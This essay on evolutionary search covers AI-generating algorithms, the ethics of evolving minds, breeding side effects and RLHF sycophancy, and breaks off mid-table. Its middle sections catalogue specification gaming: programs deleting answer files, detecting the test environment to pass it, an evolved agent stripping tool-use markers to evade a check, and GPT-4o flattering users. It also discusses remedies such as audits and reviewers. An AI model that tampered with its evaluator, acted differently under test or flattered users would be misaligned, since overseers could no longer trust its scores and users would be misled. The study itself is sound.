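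AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine produce useful software, but they don't meet Yampolskiy's conditions. Both start from a working program and rely on a trained language model to mutate it. The space of possible programs is still as large, but the search tries much better ones because the model has learned from human code.

Yampolskiy's observation still holds for evolution from scratch, but it matters less in practice, because few engineers would give up trained models just to meet his conditions. These systems also give little support to the argument from evolutionary algorithms. If one of them reached general intelligence, it would owe most of that to gradient descent and to the people who wrote the training data. Evolution would have improved an existing intelligence, whereas on Earth it started with none.

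Sarkar and colleagues' small language model is closer to a test of evolution from scratch, because evolution strategies trained all of its weights. But this training took far more computing than backpropagation, and the model still learned from existing text.

### Clune's AI-generating algorithms

Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed to automate far more of the work. He contrasts this with what he calls the manual approach, in which researchers design the parts of an intelligent system and then try to fit them together. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would itself learn how to produce general AI. Clune says that it needs three "pillars":

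- It searches for network architectures, meaning how units and layers connect. NEAT does this for small networks.
- It searches for the learning algorithms that train those networks, as AutoML-Zero does on a small scale.
- It generates the environments in which the networks learn, so that people don't have to supply every task.

Clune's main evidence is again life on Earth, where a simple algorithm produced human intelligence. He argues that either approach could reach general intelligence first, and that AI-GAs would deserve study even if they were slower, because they could show the conditions under which intelligence arises.

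The strongest AI systems of 2026 came mainly from architectures and training methods that people designed, and they learned a great deal from human writing. That writing has so far filled much of the role that Clune gave to generated environments. This doesn't refute him, because he allowed that the manual approach might win.

### Why evolution in computers stops

Generating environments is difficult because it requires open-ended evolution, a process that keeps producing new and more capable forms. Life has done this for billions of years, but no artificial system has done anything comparable.

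A search with a fixed score can't improve once it reaches the maximum, as the eight-bit strings do at 11111111. Rewarding novelty removes this limit, but a random number generator also produces endless novelty, and none of it is useful. Novelty search had this problem when Lehman and Stanley opened up their maze.

In nature, organisms keep changing the problems that other organisms face. A new plant is food for insects, and those insects are food for birds. Rui Wang, Lehman, Clune and Stanley tried to reproduce some of this in 2019 with a system called POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with simulated two-legged robots that must cross them. A new course survives only if it is neither too easy nor too hard for the current robots, and a robot trained on one course can move to another if it does better there than the robot already on it. Some robots learned to cross courses that robots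 trained by the same method on those courses alone could not.

POET's courses could vary only in features such as gaps, stumps and rough ground, which limited what the robots could learn from them. A language model that writes new environments as code can vary them far more, but it might keep reusing a few familiar structures, as language models often did in Gurkan and colleagues' experiments.

Open-endedness also reduces human control over the result. In the simplest evolutionary algorithm, people write the function that scores every candidate. In POET they wrote only a rule for accepting new courses, and evolution supplied the courses. An AI-GA that worked would produce tasks nobody had foreseen, which would favour abilities nobody had explicitly chosen. A method that copied more of what made evolution on Earth so productive would therefore tend to give its designers less control over the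 result.

### The moral cost of evolving minds

Evolution on Earth also involved enormous suffering and early death. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ creatures have lived on Earth. If simulated animals can feel, repeating evolution in a computer could create a comparable number of sentient beings, and the search would discard most of them for scoring too low. Unlike natural selection, this search would be run by someone's choice.

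The objection depends on whether software can be sentient. Chalmers holds that a system with the same internal computational structure as a person would also have the important inner aspects of a mind, including consciousness. John Searle and Ned Block argue that a perfect imitation of a brain might still have no mind. Even if Chalmers is right, an evolved program need not have a structure like a brain's. The risk is greatest for close simulations of animal nervous systems, which are what the larger computing estimates describe.

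Designers could remove many causes of suffering by leaving out hunger, disease and predators and scoring candidates on abstract problems instead. The candidates might still feel something like pain. Pain may have evolved in animals partly because it helps them learn what to avoid, and if something similar helped a program learn, selection could favour it even if the fitness function didn't directly reward it. Penalizing visible signs of distress might only produce programs that feel distress without showing it.

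A programmer can store a losing program and run it again later, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive allows, so removing it from the population needn't be like killing an animal. But storing it doesn't change what it may have experienced during the test.

If 10³⁰ simulated creatures each had a one in a million chance of being sentient, the expected number of sentient ones would be 10²⁴, so even a small chance of sentience could matter. Critics distrust this kind of reasoning because a large enough number can make almost any remote possibility seem decisive. The purpose of the search also matters. Clune wants to build AI-GAs partly out of scientific curiosity, which is a weaker justification for possible suffering than, say, curing a disease.

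The question of sentience could become practical long before anyone has the computing power to simulate a planet. Evolution strategies can already make and discard over a million altered copies of a small language model in a single training step. The copies are nearly identical and run only briefly, and there is no accepted test for whether any of them feels anything. If developers used the method on a sentient model, they would create and discard sentient copies from the first step.

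## When programs earn the score without doing the task

People who choose the selection criteria get what they have in mind only if the score captures their intention. Evolutionary searches have often found ways to score well without doing the task, but for a long time researchers mostly shared these stories by word of mouth. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 of the 90 accounts of surprising results that researchers sent them. They think the field's most common source of surprise is probably the gap between what people meant to select and what they did select.

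### Exploits before language models

Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures, built from blocks, to jump as high as possible. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. This usually produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but it sometimes produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times as high. They had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole, and instead of jumping they fell head first while the foot of the pole swung up into the air.

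GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving it, scores candidates by how many tests they pass. In one experiment, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the evaluator compared each candidate's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave every candidate a perfect score.

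Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs, like those in Avida, cope with harmful mutations. He wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. After each mutation, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level at first but then rose anyway. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. These programs passed the test and then copied themselves quickly in the normal environment.

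Ofria changed the test to use the same random mixture of inputs as the normal environment. Copying speeds still rose, because some programs now randomly performed or skipped the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds in each line of descent and removing any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

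### Exploits in code written by language models

Programs can also earn the score without doing the task when a language model writes the mutations. As a language model reads a long prompt, it stores intermediate results for each piece of text in a memory called the KV cache. Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, evolved programs that choose which entries to keep when the cache has to shrink. The score was how well the model then answered questions about the text. One mutation deleted the five characters of code that cut the list of entries to the allowed length. The resulting program kept every entry and scored highly because the evaluator did not check the limit.

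In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) evolved programs for ten problems in computer systems. In one problem, the program had to spread a language model's many subnetworks, called experts, across processors so that no processor got too much work. One candidate achieved a good balance by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers then required at least one copy of every expert.

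A third case comes from Oved and colleagues' comparison of evolution with independent sampling, in which one task was to schedule 300 database transactions. The highest-scoring program scheduled only three of them. It scored about 21,000, while the best program that scheduled all 300 scored about 4,400.

Zhang and colleagues tried to use the Darwin Gödel Machine to correct a fault in coding agents, which sometimes claim to have used a tool they never ran. The check for this fault relied on markers that showed real tool use. One evolved agent removed the markers, so the check no longer detected the fault, but the fault remained. Like the GenProg candidate that deleted the answer files, this agent interfered with the evidence used to score it.

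In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) extend the 2018 collection to other kinds of machine learning, with 26 cases, 16 of them newly documented. They argue that large pretrained models have not removed the problem and can make it worse. They also point out that exploits and real discoveries come from the same process of rewarding whatever works. One such discovery was a move that broke the conventions of expert play and helped the Go program AlphaGo win a game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

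Both collections chose cases because they were surprising, so they can't show how common exploits are. Oved and colleagues give some figures. They checked whether the best program from each evolutionary run did the work:

| Task | What the scorer accepted | Runs whose best program did this |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling database transactions | Scheduling 3 of 300 transactions | 3 of 120 |
| Planning a data broadcast | Sending none of the data | 2 of 113 |
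| Planning a data broadcast | Misreporting the plan's cost | 2 of 113 |
| Scheduling language-model requests | Serving 2% of requests | 22 of 120 |
| Packing circles in a square | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |
| Heilbronn problem | No exploit found | 0 of 120 |

In most tasks, few runs ended in an exploit, but the rate ranged from zero to 18% across tasks. The rate also depended on the language model. When the researchers repeated the transaction task with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning programs they checked scheduled every transaction.

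### Why selection spreads an exploit

An exploit is often easier to reach than a real solution. The cache exploit required deleting five characters, whereas a better cache program requires a better way to tell which entries matter.

Offspring can also inherit an exploit because it is part of the program's code, unlike a high score that came from a lucky test run. If a program with an exploit outscores all the others, its descendants would fill a population of 100 in about nine generations, assuming tournaments of two and ignoring mutation.

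Recent systems can concentrate reproduction even more. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, evolved programs that place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 to make the sum of their radii as large as possible. They used five islands of at most five programs each. The system took 70% of parents from the top fifth by score, which on a full island is a single program, so an exploit with the highest score would be the parent of about 70% of that island's new programs. After every 50 programs, the system copied the best ones to neighbouring islands.

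In Oved and colleagues' worst run on the transaction task, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates matched the exploit's score. So many versions may have survived because a scheduler that does almost none of its job has little for a mutation to break.

Repeating a search and keeping only the best result increases the risk of selecting an exploit. Of the 120 transaction runs, 3 (2.5%) ended in an exploit. If every run independently has that chance, there is a 64% chance that at least one of a system's 40 runs will end in an exploit, and that run will usually have the highest score. In the experiment, exploits inflated the best result for two of the three systems.

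Ishibashi and colleagues warn that one exploit can make the rest of a search meaningless. With the stronger of their two language models, however, searches without any review found valid arrangements as good as any in the study, even though they also recorded exploits with enormous scores. The islands may have protected some valid programs, or the searches may have found them before the exploits spread.

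### A model of selecting on an imperfect score

Even without a deliberate gap in the rules, an imperfect score makes selection less effective. Suppose that each candidate's score S is its true value V plus an independent error E:

S = V + E

Let V and E both follow bell curves with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The result for 1,000 candidates then follows in three steps:

1. The variances add up to 2, so the score has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.
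2. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best score therefore averages 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.58.
3. True value and error vary equally, so each accounts on average for half of a high score. The winner's expected true value is 2.29.

Selecting directly on true value would have given 3.24. The imperfect score therefore loses about 29% of the possible gain, and it makes the winner look twice as good as it is. The same calculation for other numbers of candidates gives these averages:

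| Candidates | Best score | True value of the candidate with the best score | Highest true value in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

In this model, a larger search still finds better candidates, but their scores overstate their value by more. Testing each candidate several times also helps if the errors are random. With 1,000 candidates, selecting on the average of four independent tests instead of a single test raises the winner's expected true value from 2.29 to 2.90. Repeated tests don't help against an exploit that gets the same wrong score every time.

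Errors from exploits can also be heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than they would be under a bell curve. The circles in Ishibashi and colleagues' problem can't cover more than the area of the square, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. But some programs in the unreviewed searches scored over 10 billion.

Suppose one candidate in 1,000 also has an exploit that adds 10 points to its score. That candidate will nearly always beat every candidate without one, whatever its true value. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates now has an expected true value of about 1.6, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 only about 1.0. The larger search does worse because it has a 63% chance of including a candidate with an exploit, compared with about 10% for the smaller one.

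In this example, all exploits add the same amount, so a very large search would eventually select the best of many exploits. The result is worse if errors have no upper limit. Suppose that the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. One candidate in 1,000 then has an error above 10, but only about one in 10²³ has a true value above 10. A score far above the others almost certainly comes from error, so it gives almost no information about true value. As the search grows, the winner's expected true value falls towards that of a randomly chosen candidate.

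The model assumes that error and true value are unrelated, which makes the score look more reliable than it is. An exploit often scores well because it skips the task, as in the schedule with three transactions, so its true value may be well below average.

### Checking the output

The most direct remedy is to have the evaluator check that a candidate has done the task. Poudel and colleagues' evaluator rejects any cache program that returns the wrong number of entries, instead of giving it a low score. In Oved and colleagues' audit, the two tasks without exploits both had scorers that check the output. Those tasks also differed from the rest in other ways, so the checks may not fully explain why they had no exploits.

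A check covers only the failures its author has thought of. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using the physicists' energy formula. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the formula, but the next search produced a result that violated another law of physics. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

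Ishibashi and colleagues also found exploits in circle packing, where Oved and colleagues had found none. One possible reason is that Ishibashi and colleagues used their language model as a coding agent, which could read and run code in a directory that also held the evaluator. In Oved and colleagues' experiments, the model only proposed programs. The two groups also used different models.

### Hidden tests and restricted edits

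Hidden tests, which the search never uses for selection, can reveal when a program fits the visible tests too closely. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine's best Polyglot agent gained less on the full benchmark than on the tasks used in the search. Cheng and colleagues found that programs evolved on a single pattern of cloud-computer availability did worse on other patterns.

Hidden tests are less useful when the scoring rule is faulty. A scheduler that leaves out 297 transactions would probably get a high score on new transactions too, because the same scorer would accept the result. None of these studies measured how many exploits hidden tests prevent.

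Another remedy is to let the language model change only a marked part of the program. Cheng and colleagues report that exploits were more frequent and harder to spot when the model could rewrite whole files. In a task that involved assigning models to processors, one rewritten program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error and ran without a limit. In the broadcast task, a program cut its costs by 90% by not sending some of the data. Restricting edits would have blocked both changes, but the size of the effect is unknown because the researchers give examples without rates.

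Restricting edits also limits what the search can find. Cheng and colleagues recommend starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites when the search needs more variety. The Darwin Gödel Machine can't restrict edits much because its agents improve by rewriting their own code.

### A second reviewer

Ishibashi and colleagues had a second AI agent read each program and exclude suspected exploits from becoming parents. All their searches had the same token budget, which also had to cover the reviews. The table shows the results for agents that could not look up earlier attempts, with the number of programs and the share flagged averaged over two runs:

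| Model writing the programs | Reviewer | Programs tested | Flagged as exploits | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | – | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 |

After the searches without a reviewer, the researchers discarded all scores above 3. The table shows no gain from the reviewer over using this cutoff alone, although the researchers say that the reviewer improved the stronger model's results. When agents could look up earlier attempts, the reviewer flagged 16.6% of the stronger model's programs, and the best score was slightly lower than without a reviewer. The reviewer also reduced the number of programs this model produced by about a quarter.

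This is a poor test of how useful a reviewer could be. Geometry makes it easy to reject impossible scores in circle packing, but many other tasks have no known upper limit. The study also doesn't report how many flagged programs were exploits or how many exploits the reviewer missed. Two runs per setting give only weak support for the researchers' claim that more capable models produce more exploits.

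### Audits

Audits after a search have the clearest measured effect. Oved and colleagues reran programs and checked their output directly. To save time, they did this only when a program would have become the best so far in its run, so each run needed about six checks instead of 200.

One of the three evolutionary systems had looked far better than the others on the transaction task only because of an exploit. Before the audit, its best result was 5.06 times as good as independent sampling's. Afterwards, it was 1.02 times as good. The second system's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02. The third had no exploits among its winners, and its ratio stayed at 1.04.

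An audit can correct the conclusion, but the search effort is still wasted. In three transaction runs, all the top programs were exploits, so the researchers had to leave those runs out. They suggest recording during the search how much of the task each candidate completes, which would make most later checks unnecessary.

Rerunning a program does not catch every exploit. Some broadcast programs calculated their costs from data they had altered, so a second run gave the same false figure. Oved and colleagues found these programs only by comparing the data with the actual network.

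### The written criterion and the intention behind it

These cases support the weaker version of the claim about human selection, that different criteria lead to different results. Krcah's first score produced towers and his second produced creatures with long poles, because selection favoured what each score rewarded. The same cases refute the stronger version, that people who choose the criteria get the system they had in mind. Krcah wanted creatures that jump and chose both scores himself, but neither score produced them.

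People can often correct these mistakes, as a defender of the stronger version could point out. Lehman and colleagues report that GenProg produced properly repaired programs once researchers improved the tests or banned certain behaviour. But people can only correct an exploit they notice, and many of the known cases were absurd enough to attract attention. One of the broadcast programs that misreported its cost raised its system's lead over independent sampling from 5% to 8%. Without a check against the actual network, a gain of that size looks like an ordinary improvement.

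## What animal breeding shows about side effects of selection

Even when a score rewards exactly what its author wants, selecting on it can bring unwanted changes, because offspring inherit many traits together. Animal breeders have long had to deal with these side effects, called correlated responses, and geneticists have equations that predict them.

### The breeder's equation

The simplest equation predicts how far one generation of selection will move a single trait:

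R = h² × S

- S, the selection differential, is the mean of the chosen parents minus the mean of the whole population.
- h², the heritability, is the share of the trait's variation that comes from genes whose effects add up.
- R, the response, is the mean of the offspring minus the old mean of the population.

Suppose chickens in a flock weigh 2.0 kg on average and a breeder breeds from birds that average 2.4 kg. If the heritability (h²) is 0.3, the offspring should average 2.12 kg. The other 0.28 kg of the parents' advantage came from causes they don't pass on, such as better feeding. In the Price equation, the parents' 0.4 kg advantage (S) is the selection term, and h² is the fraction of it that the offspring inherit.

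### Lande's equation for several traits

The geneticist Russell Lande extended the equation to traits that change together. *Linking quantitative genetics with community-level performance* gives his version as:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here Δz̄ lists the changes in the traits' means. β lists the selection gradients, which measure how steeply relative fitness rises with each trait when the others stay the same. G is a table of genetic variances and covariances. A positive covariance means that genes which raise one trait tend to raise the other. For two traits, the equation becomes:

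change in trait 1 = G₁₁β₁ + G₁₂β₂

change in trait 2 = G₂₁β₁ + G₂₂β₂

Suppose the two variances are 0.4 and 0.5 and the covariance is 0.2, so that G = [[0.4, 0.2], [0.2, 0.5]]. A breeder who wants more of trait 1 could select in either of these ways:

| Selection | β | Change in trait 1 | Change in trait 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On trait 1 only | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| On trait 1, holding trait 2 still | (1, −0.4) | 0.4 − 0.08 = 0.32 | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 |

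In the first row, trait 2 changes half as much as trait 1, although nobody selected for it. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* calls this an indirect response. In the second row, the breeder selects against trait 2 just strongly enough to cancel this response, and loses 20% of the gain in trait 1.

The share of the gain lost equals the square of the genetic correlation, here 0.2² / (0.4 × 0.5) = 0.2. If the correlation were 0.9, holding trait 2 constant would remove 81% of the gain, and with a perfect correlation no progress would be possible.

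The breeder also needs to know which second trait to measure and to have a good estimate of G. *Analysis of historical selection in winter wheat* found that the equation had limited practical use for inferring past selection, partly because G changes as selection proceeds. Supplying the true G in simulations did not fully solve the problem. *Unidirectional response to bidirectional selection on body size II. Quantitative genetics* examines a case in which breeding for larger and for smaller bodies changed size in only one direction.

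### Hens selected by the cage

Laying hens that share a cage can injure and kill each other by pecking, which is why farmers often trim their beaks. A breeder who picks the hens that lay the most eggs may make the pecking worse. Suppose aggression lets a hen lay 10 more eggs a year but causes each of her eight cage mates to lay 5 fewer. She looks like the best hen in the cage, even though her aggression reduces the cage's total by 30 eggs a year.

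In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began an experiment that scored whole cages instead. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, describes how he housed the daughters of each cock together and kept or rejected each family as a group. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, each cage held nine birds. These were the results:

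| Yearly measure | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Eggs per hen housed rose mostly because survival doubled, while the daily rate of laying rose by about 31%. By generation 6, selected hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens in individual cages (9.1%). Muir concluded that beak-trimming might no longer be necessary.

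Muir didn't breed a parallel line from the best individual hens, so his experiment can't show how much worse that method would have done. Because he kept the unselected hens in single cages, the fall from 68% compares the selected line only with its own earlier generation. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996) later made a fuller comparison of selected, unselected and commercial hens in both single and shared cages. But the commercial strain had a different ancestry, so comparing it with the selected hens doesn't isolate the effect of scoring cages.

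Researchers have also compared group and individual selection directly in other species. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* describes an experiment by Goodnight on the small plant *Arabidopsis*, in which leaf area increased or decreased as intended under group selection but did not respond to individual selection. Wade found a similar contrast when he selected flour beetles for population size. These results suggest that genes which help an individual can harm its neighbours. A group's score includes that harm, even if the breeder never measures aggression.

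### Broilers bred for growth

*Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (Knowles, Kestin and colleagues, 2008) reports that the growth rate of broilers, chickens raised for meat, rose from 25 to 100 g a day over 50 years of intense selection. The researchers assessed how well 51,000 birds from 176 commercial flocks walked. At an average age of 40 days, 27.6% walked poorly and 3.3% could barely walk, even though farmers had already culled some of the lame birds.

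Fast growth also strains the heart. A broiler's body can need more oxygen than its heart and lungs supply, and some birds die of heart failure, often after fluid builds up in the abdomen.

Comparisons of breeds and growth rates give better evidence that breeding caused the lameness than the survey by Knowles and colleagues, which doesn't show this on its own. *Impact of Growth Rate on the Welfare of Broilers* reports that, across 13 breeds and strains, birds above 1.25 kg became lamer as they got heavier. Growth rate mattered even at equal weight, with birds that reached 2.7 kg in 54 days scoring one point worse for walking than birds that took 81 days.

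Another study in the same review compared birds of a single breed, some of which were given less feed. Those that gained 48 g a day walked better than those that gained 66 g. So fast growth itself causes part of the damage, and separate effects of the same genes can't explain all of it.

*Locomotor Health in Modern Broiler Chickens* cautions against attributing leg disorders to selection for growth alone, because selection also changed the birds' breast muscles, proportions and distribution of weight. Feeding, housing and infections also affect leg health. A Danish study, *Effects of broiler strain and stocking density on causes of death*, found leg disorders in more than 10% of birds that had died or that farmers had put down, with no significant difference between production types. This is weak evidence against a genetic effect, because the study examined causes of death, not how well living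 birds walked.

### The farm foxes

The best-known and most disputed example of side effects in breeding is the silver fox experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959. He started with 30 males and 100 females from fur farms and bred for tameness, choosing the foxes that reacted least fearfully when someone put a hand into their cage. In the usual account, ten generations turned wild foxes into animals that sought human attention and also had floppy ears, curled tails and white patches. Many domesticated animals share such traits, which biologists call the domestication syndrome. Belyaev thought that selecting for tameness had produced them all.

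Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019) point out in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* that the foxes weren't wild, because their ancestors came from fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. Some farmers there had deliberately selected for white markings, and photographs from the 1920s show a fox resting calmly in a man's arms. Some of the Canadian foxes also had floppy ears.

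Lord and colleagues set three conditions for calling a trait a result of selection for tameness. It must appear or spread when the selection starts, it must be significantly more common in the selected population, and within that population the tamer animals must be more likely to have it. They found no trait that met all three. The published frequencies also vary a good deal:

| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected farm foxes |
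|---|---|---|
| White spotting | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Ears that stay floppy beyond three weeks | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Even the large differences could be due to genetic drift, because both populations were small. For example, if a gene variant starts at 5% in a population with the equivalent of 50 equally successful breeders, its frequency after 20 generations without selection has a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Belyaev's foxes had also passed through at least three bottlenecks, when a few animals founded the Canadian farms, the Russian farms and then the experiment.

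Other researchers disagree with parts of this criticism. *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* accepts some of the points about the foxes' origin but argues that the three conditions are too strict and exclude traits that most domesticated animals share. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* reports the archaeologist Melinda Zeder's reply that finding the syndrome in the founding foxes can't refute its existence. Science News' *Russian foxes bred for tameness may not be the domestication story* reports that Lyudmila Trut, who has worked on the experiment from the start, also disputes the criticism. She accepts that some of the fur-farm foxes were already fairly calm but says they made up less than 10%.

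A small study of fox skulls partly supports both sides. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* found that wild foxes differed more from selected and unselected farm foxes than the two farm groups differed from each other. Much of the change therefore probably came before Belyaev began selecting foxes. But the two farm groups also differed significantly.

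Selection clearly made the foxes tamer. It may also have lengthened their breeding season, since less fearful foxes have lower levels of stress hormones and chronic stress limits breeding in captivity. The white spots and floppy ears are much weaker evidence of a correlated response, because unselected traits can also change by chance in a single selected population, as they can in a single run of an evolutionary algorithm.

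### Flattery as a side effect of approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because the updated model flattered its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to flatter and agree with the user.

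OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes that the new reward and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Weakening that signal would be like reducing the selection against trait 2 in the earlier example. But OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it had changed several things at once, so we can't tell from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

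This was gradient training by reinforcement learning, not an evolutionary algorithm, since no population of models competed or had offspring. The comparison with breeding rests on a mathematical similarity.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealized form of such training, which raises rewards while limiting how far the model moves from its starting behaviour. For any behaviour g, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, the change in its average is:

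change in g = Cov(g, w)

Here w is the weight training gives a response relative to the average, and it rises with the response's reward. The covariance is taken over the responses the starting model would give to the same prompt. It has the same form as the selection term in the Price equation, with responses in place of parents.

For example, suppose a model agrees with a false claim in 20% of its responses, and training gives each of those responses 1.5 times the weight of one that corrects the user. The rate of agreement rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.8), or 27%. If the model had agreed only 1% of the time, the rate would rise to 1.5%, because there would be little variation for the reward to act on.

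Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts that contained a user's mistake. Publicly available reward models scored the agreeing responses higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several new responses increased sycophancy on those prompts but reduced it on the others.

Shapira and colleagues also calculate the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it, which corresponds to holding trait 2 constant in breeding. In the example above, the penalty would cancel the factor of 1.5 and leave agreement at 20%. They have not measured how much of the usual benefit of training would remain under this penalty. They also warn that training could exploit errors in the program that detects agreement.

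### How much flattery comes from selecting for approval

Several newer measurements suggest that approval explains only part of the problem. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models whose developers had published versions from different stages of training. They compared each model before and after preference training, which teaches a model to favour the kinds of responses that human or AI judges prefer. The table shows the percentage of sycophantic responses on three tests:

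| Test | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer under pressure | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Echoing the user's opinions | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Flattery and evasion in personal advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points, but the average change across all nine was about 0.3 points. Most of the sycophancy in these models was present before preference training, which people usually blame for it.

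The models were small, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and the result may not hold for larger ones. Developers had also trained them on example answers written by other models that had already gone through preference training, so some of the sycophancy may have come from that earlier selection for approval.

Findings about sycophancy also depend on how it is measured. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that counting changed answers does not separate how strongly a user's claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its first answer. Later training mainly affects the second. The paper also cites a comparison of 17 models in which training for human preferences did increase sycophancy.

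In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how much people favored agreeable responses. For three sets of human judgments, they took how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one and subtracted how often it was the less agreeable one. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and were often largest where agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was +23.4 points in votes from an open website but −2.3 points in a dataset designed to represent diverse values.

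Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model using an AI judge instead of human judges. Grading instructions that emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness led to 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions that suppressed them. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others. Placing a matching profile of the user before the question, without any training, caused a larger increase of 6.97 points across 14 models.

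These results make it plausible that flattery is a correlated response to selecting for approval. The response is often small, and its size depends on the people or programs that give the approval and on what the model had already learned.

### What AI developers can do that breeders cannot

Breeders usually have to remove a side effect through further breeding, but AI developers can change a model directly. For each model family, Yang and colleagues found a pattern in the network's internal signals that separated sycophantic answers from other answers, then strengthened or weakened it while the model was running. On 20 test prompts, strengthening it raised SmolLM3's average sycophancy score from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100. Weakening it lowered the scores of all three models, but only OLMo 3's fall, from 27.2 to 16.2, was clearly larger than chance variation. The answers remained coherent, though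 a test this small can't rule out other side effects.

Developers can also retrain a model on examples that show one trait without the other, such as friendly answers that correct the user. A breeder can select against an unwanted trait but can't produce animals to order that have only the useful one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking preference data for places where it rewards agreement with bad claims, and giving those examples less weight.

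Exact copies make testing easier as well. A developer can give the same thousand questions to two copies of a model that differ in only one way, whereas two hens differ in both their genes and their experiences. If the new version is worse, the developer can go back to the old one. OpenAI took about 24 hours to return ChatGPT's users to an earlier version of GPT-4o.

The comparison with breeding is also less exact than Lande's equation might suggest. Developers have no established table of covariances showing which traits will change together, and these relationships can change with the training data. Direct editing and exact copies are most useful once developers know what to look for. Before the April update, OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in a small trial liked it.

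## Whether selecting behaviour settles what a system pursues

A test shows what a program does in one situation. People who select programs by testing them usually want a program that will also do the right thing in situations they never tried.

### What passing the tests leaves open

Suppose a program controls a ticket gate. It receives four binary digits, which record whether the passenger has a valid ticket, whether it is rush hour, whether it is dark and whether it is raining. The designer wants the gate to open for anyone with a ticket. A program can answer yes or no to each of the 16 possible inputs, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible functions from inputs to answers.

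The designer tests every combination except the four in which it is both dark and raining. Each of the 12 tests rules out half of the remaining functions, which leaves 65,536 / 2¹² = 16. All 16 pass every test, but no two of them give the same answers on a dark, rainy evening. Here are four of them:

| Function, when it is dark and raining | Ticket, quiet | Ticket, rush hour | No ticket, quiet | No ticket, rush hour |
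|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens for ticket holders | yes | yes | no | no |
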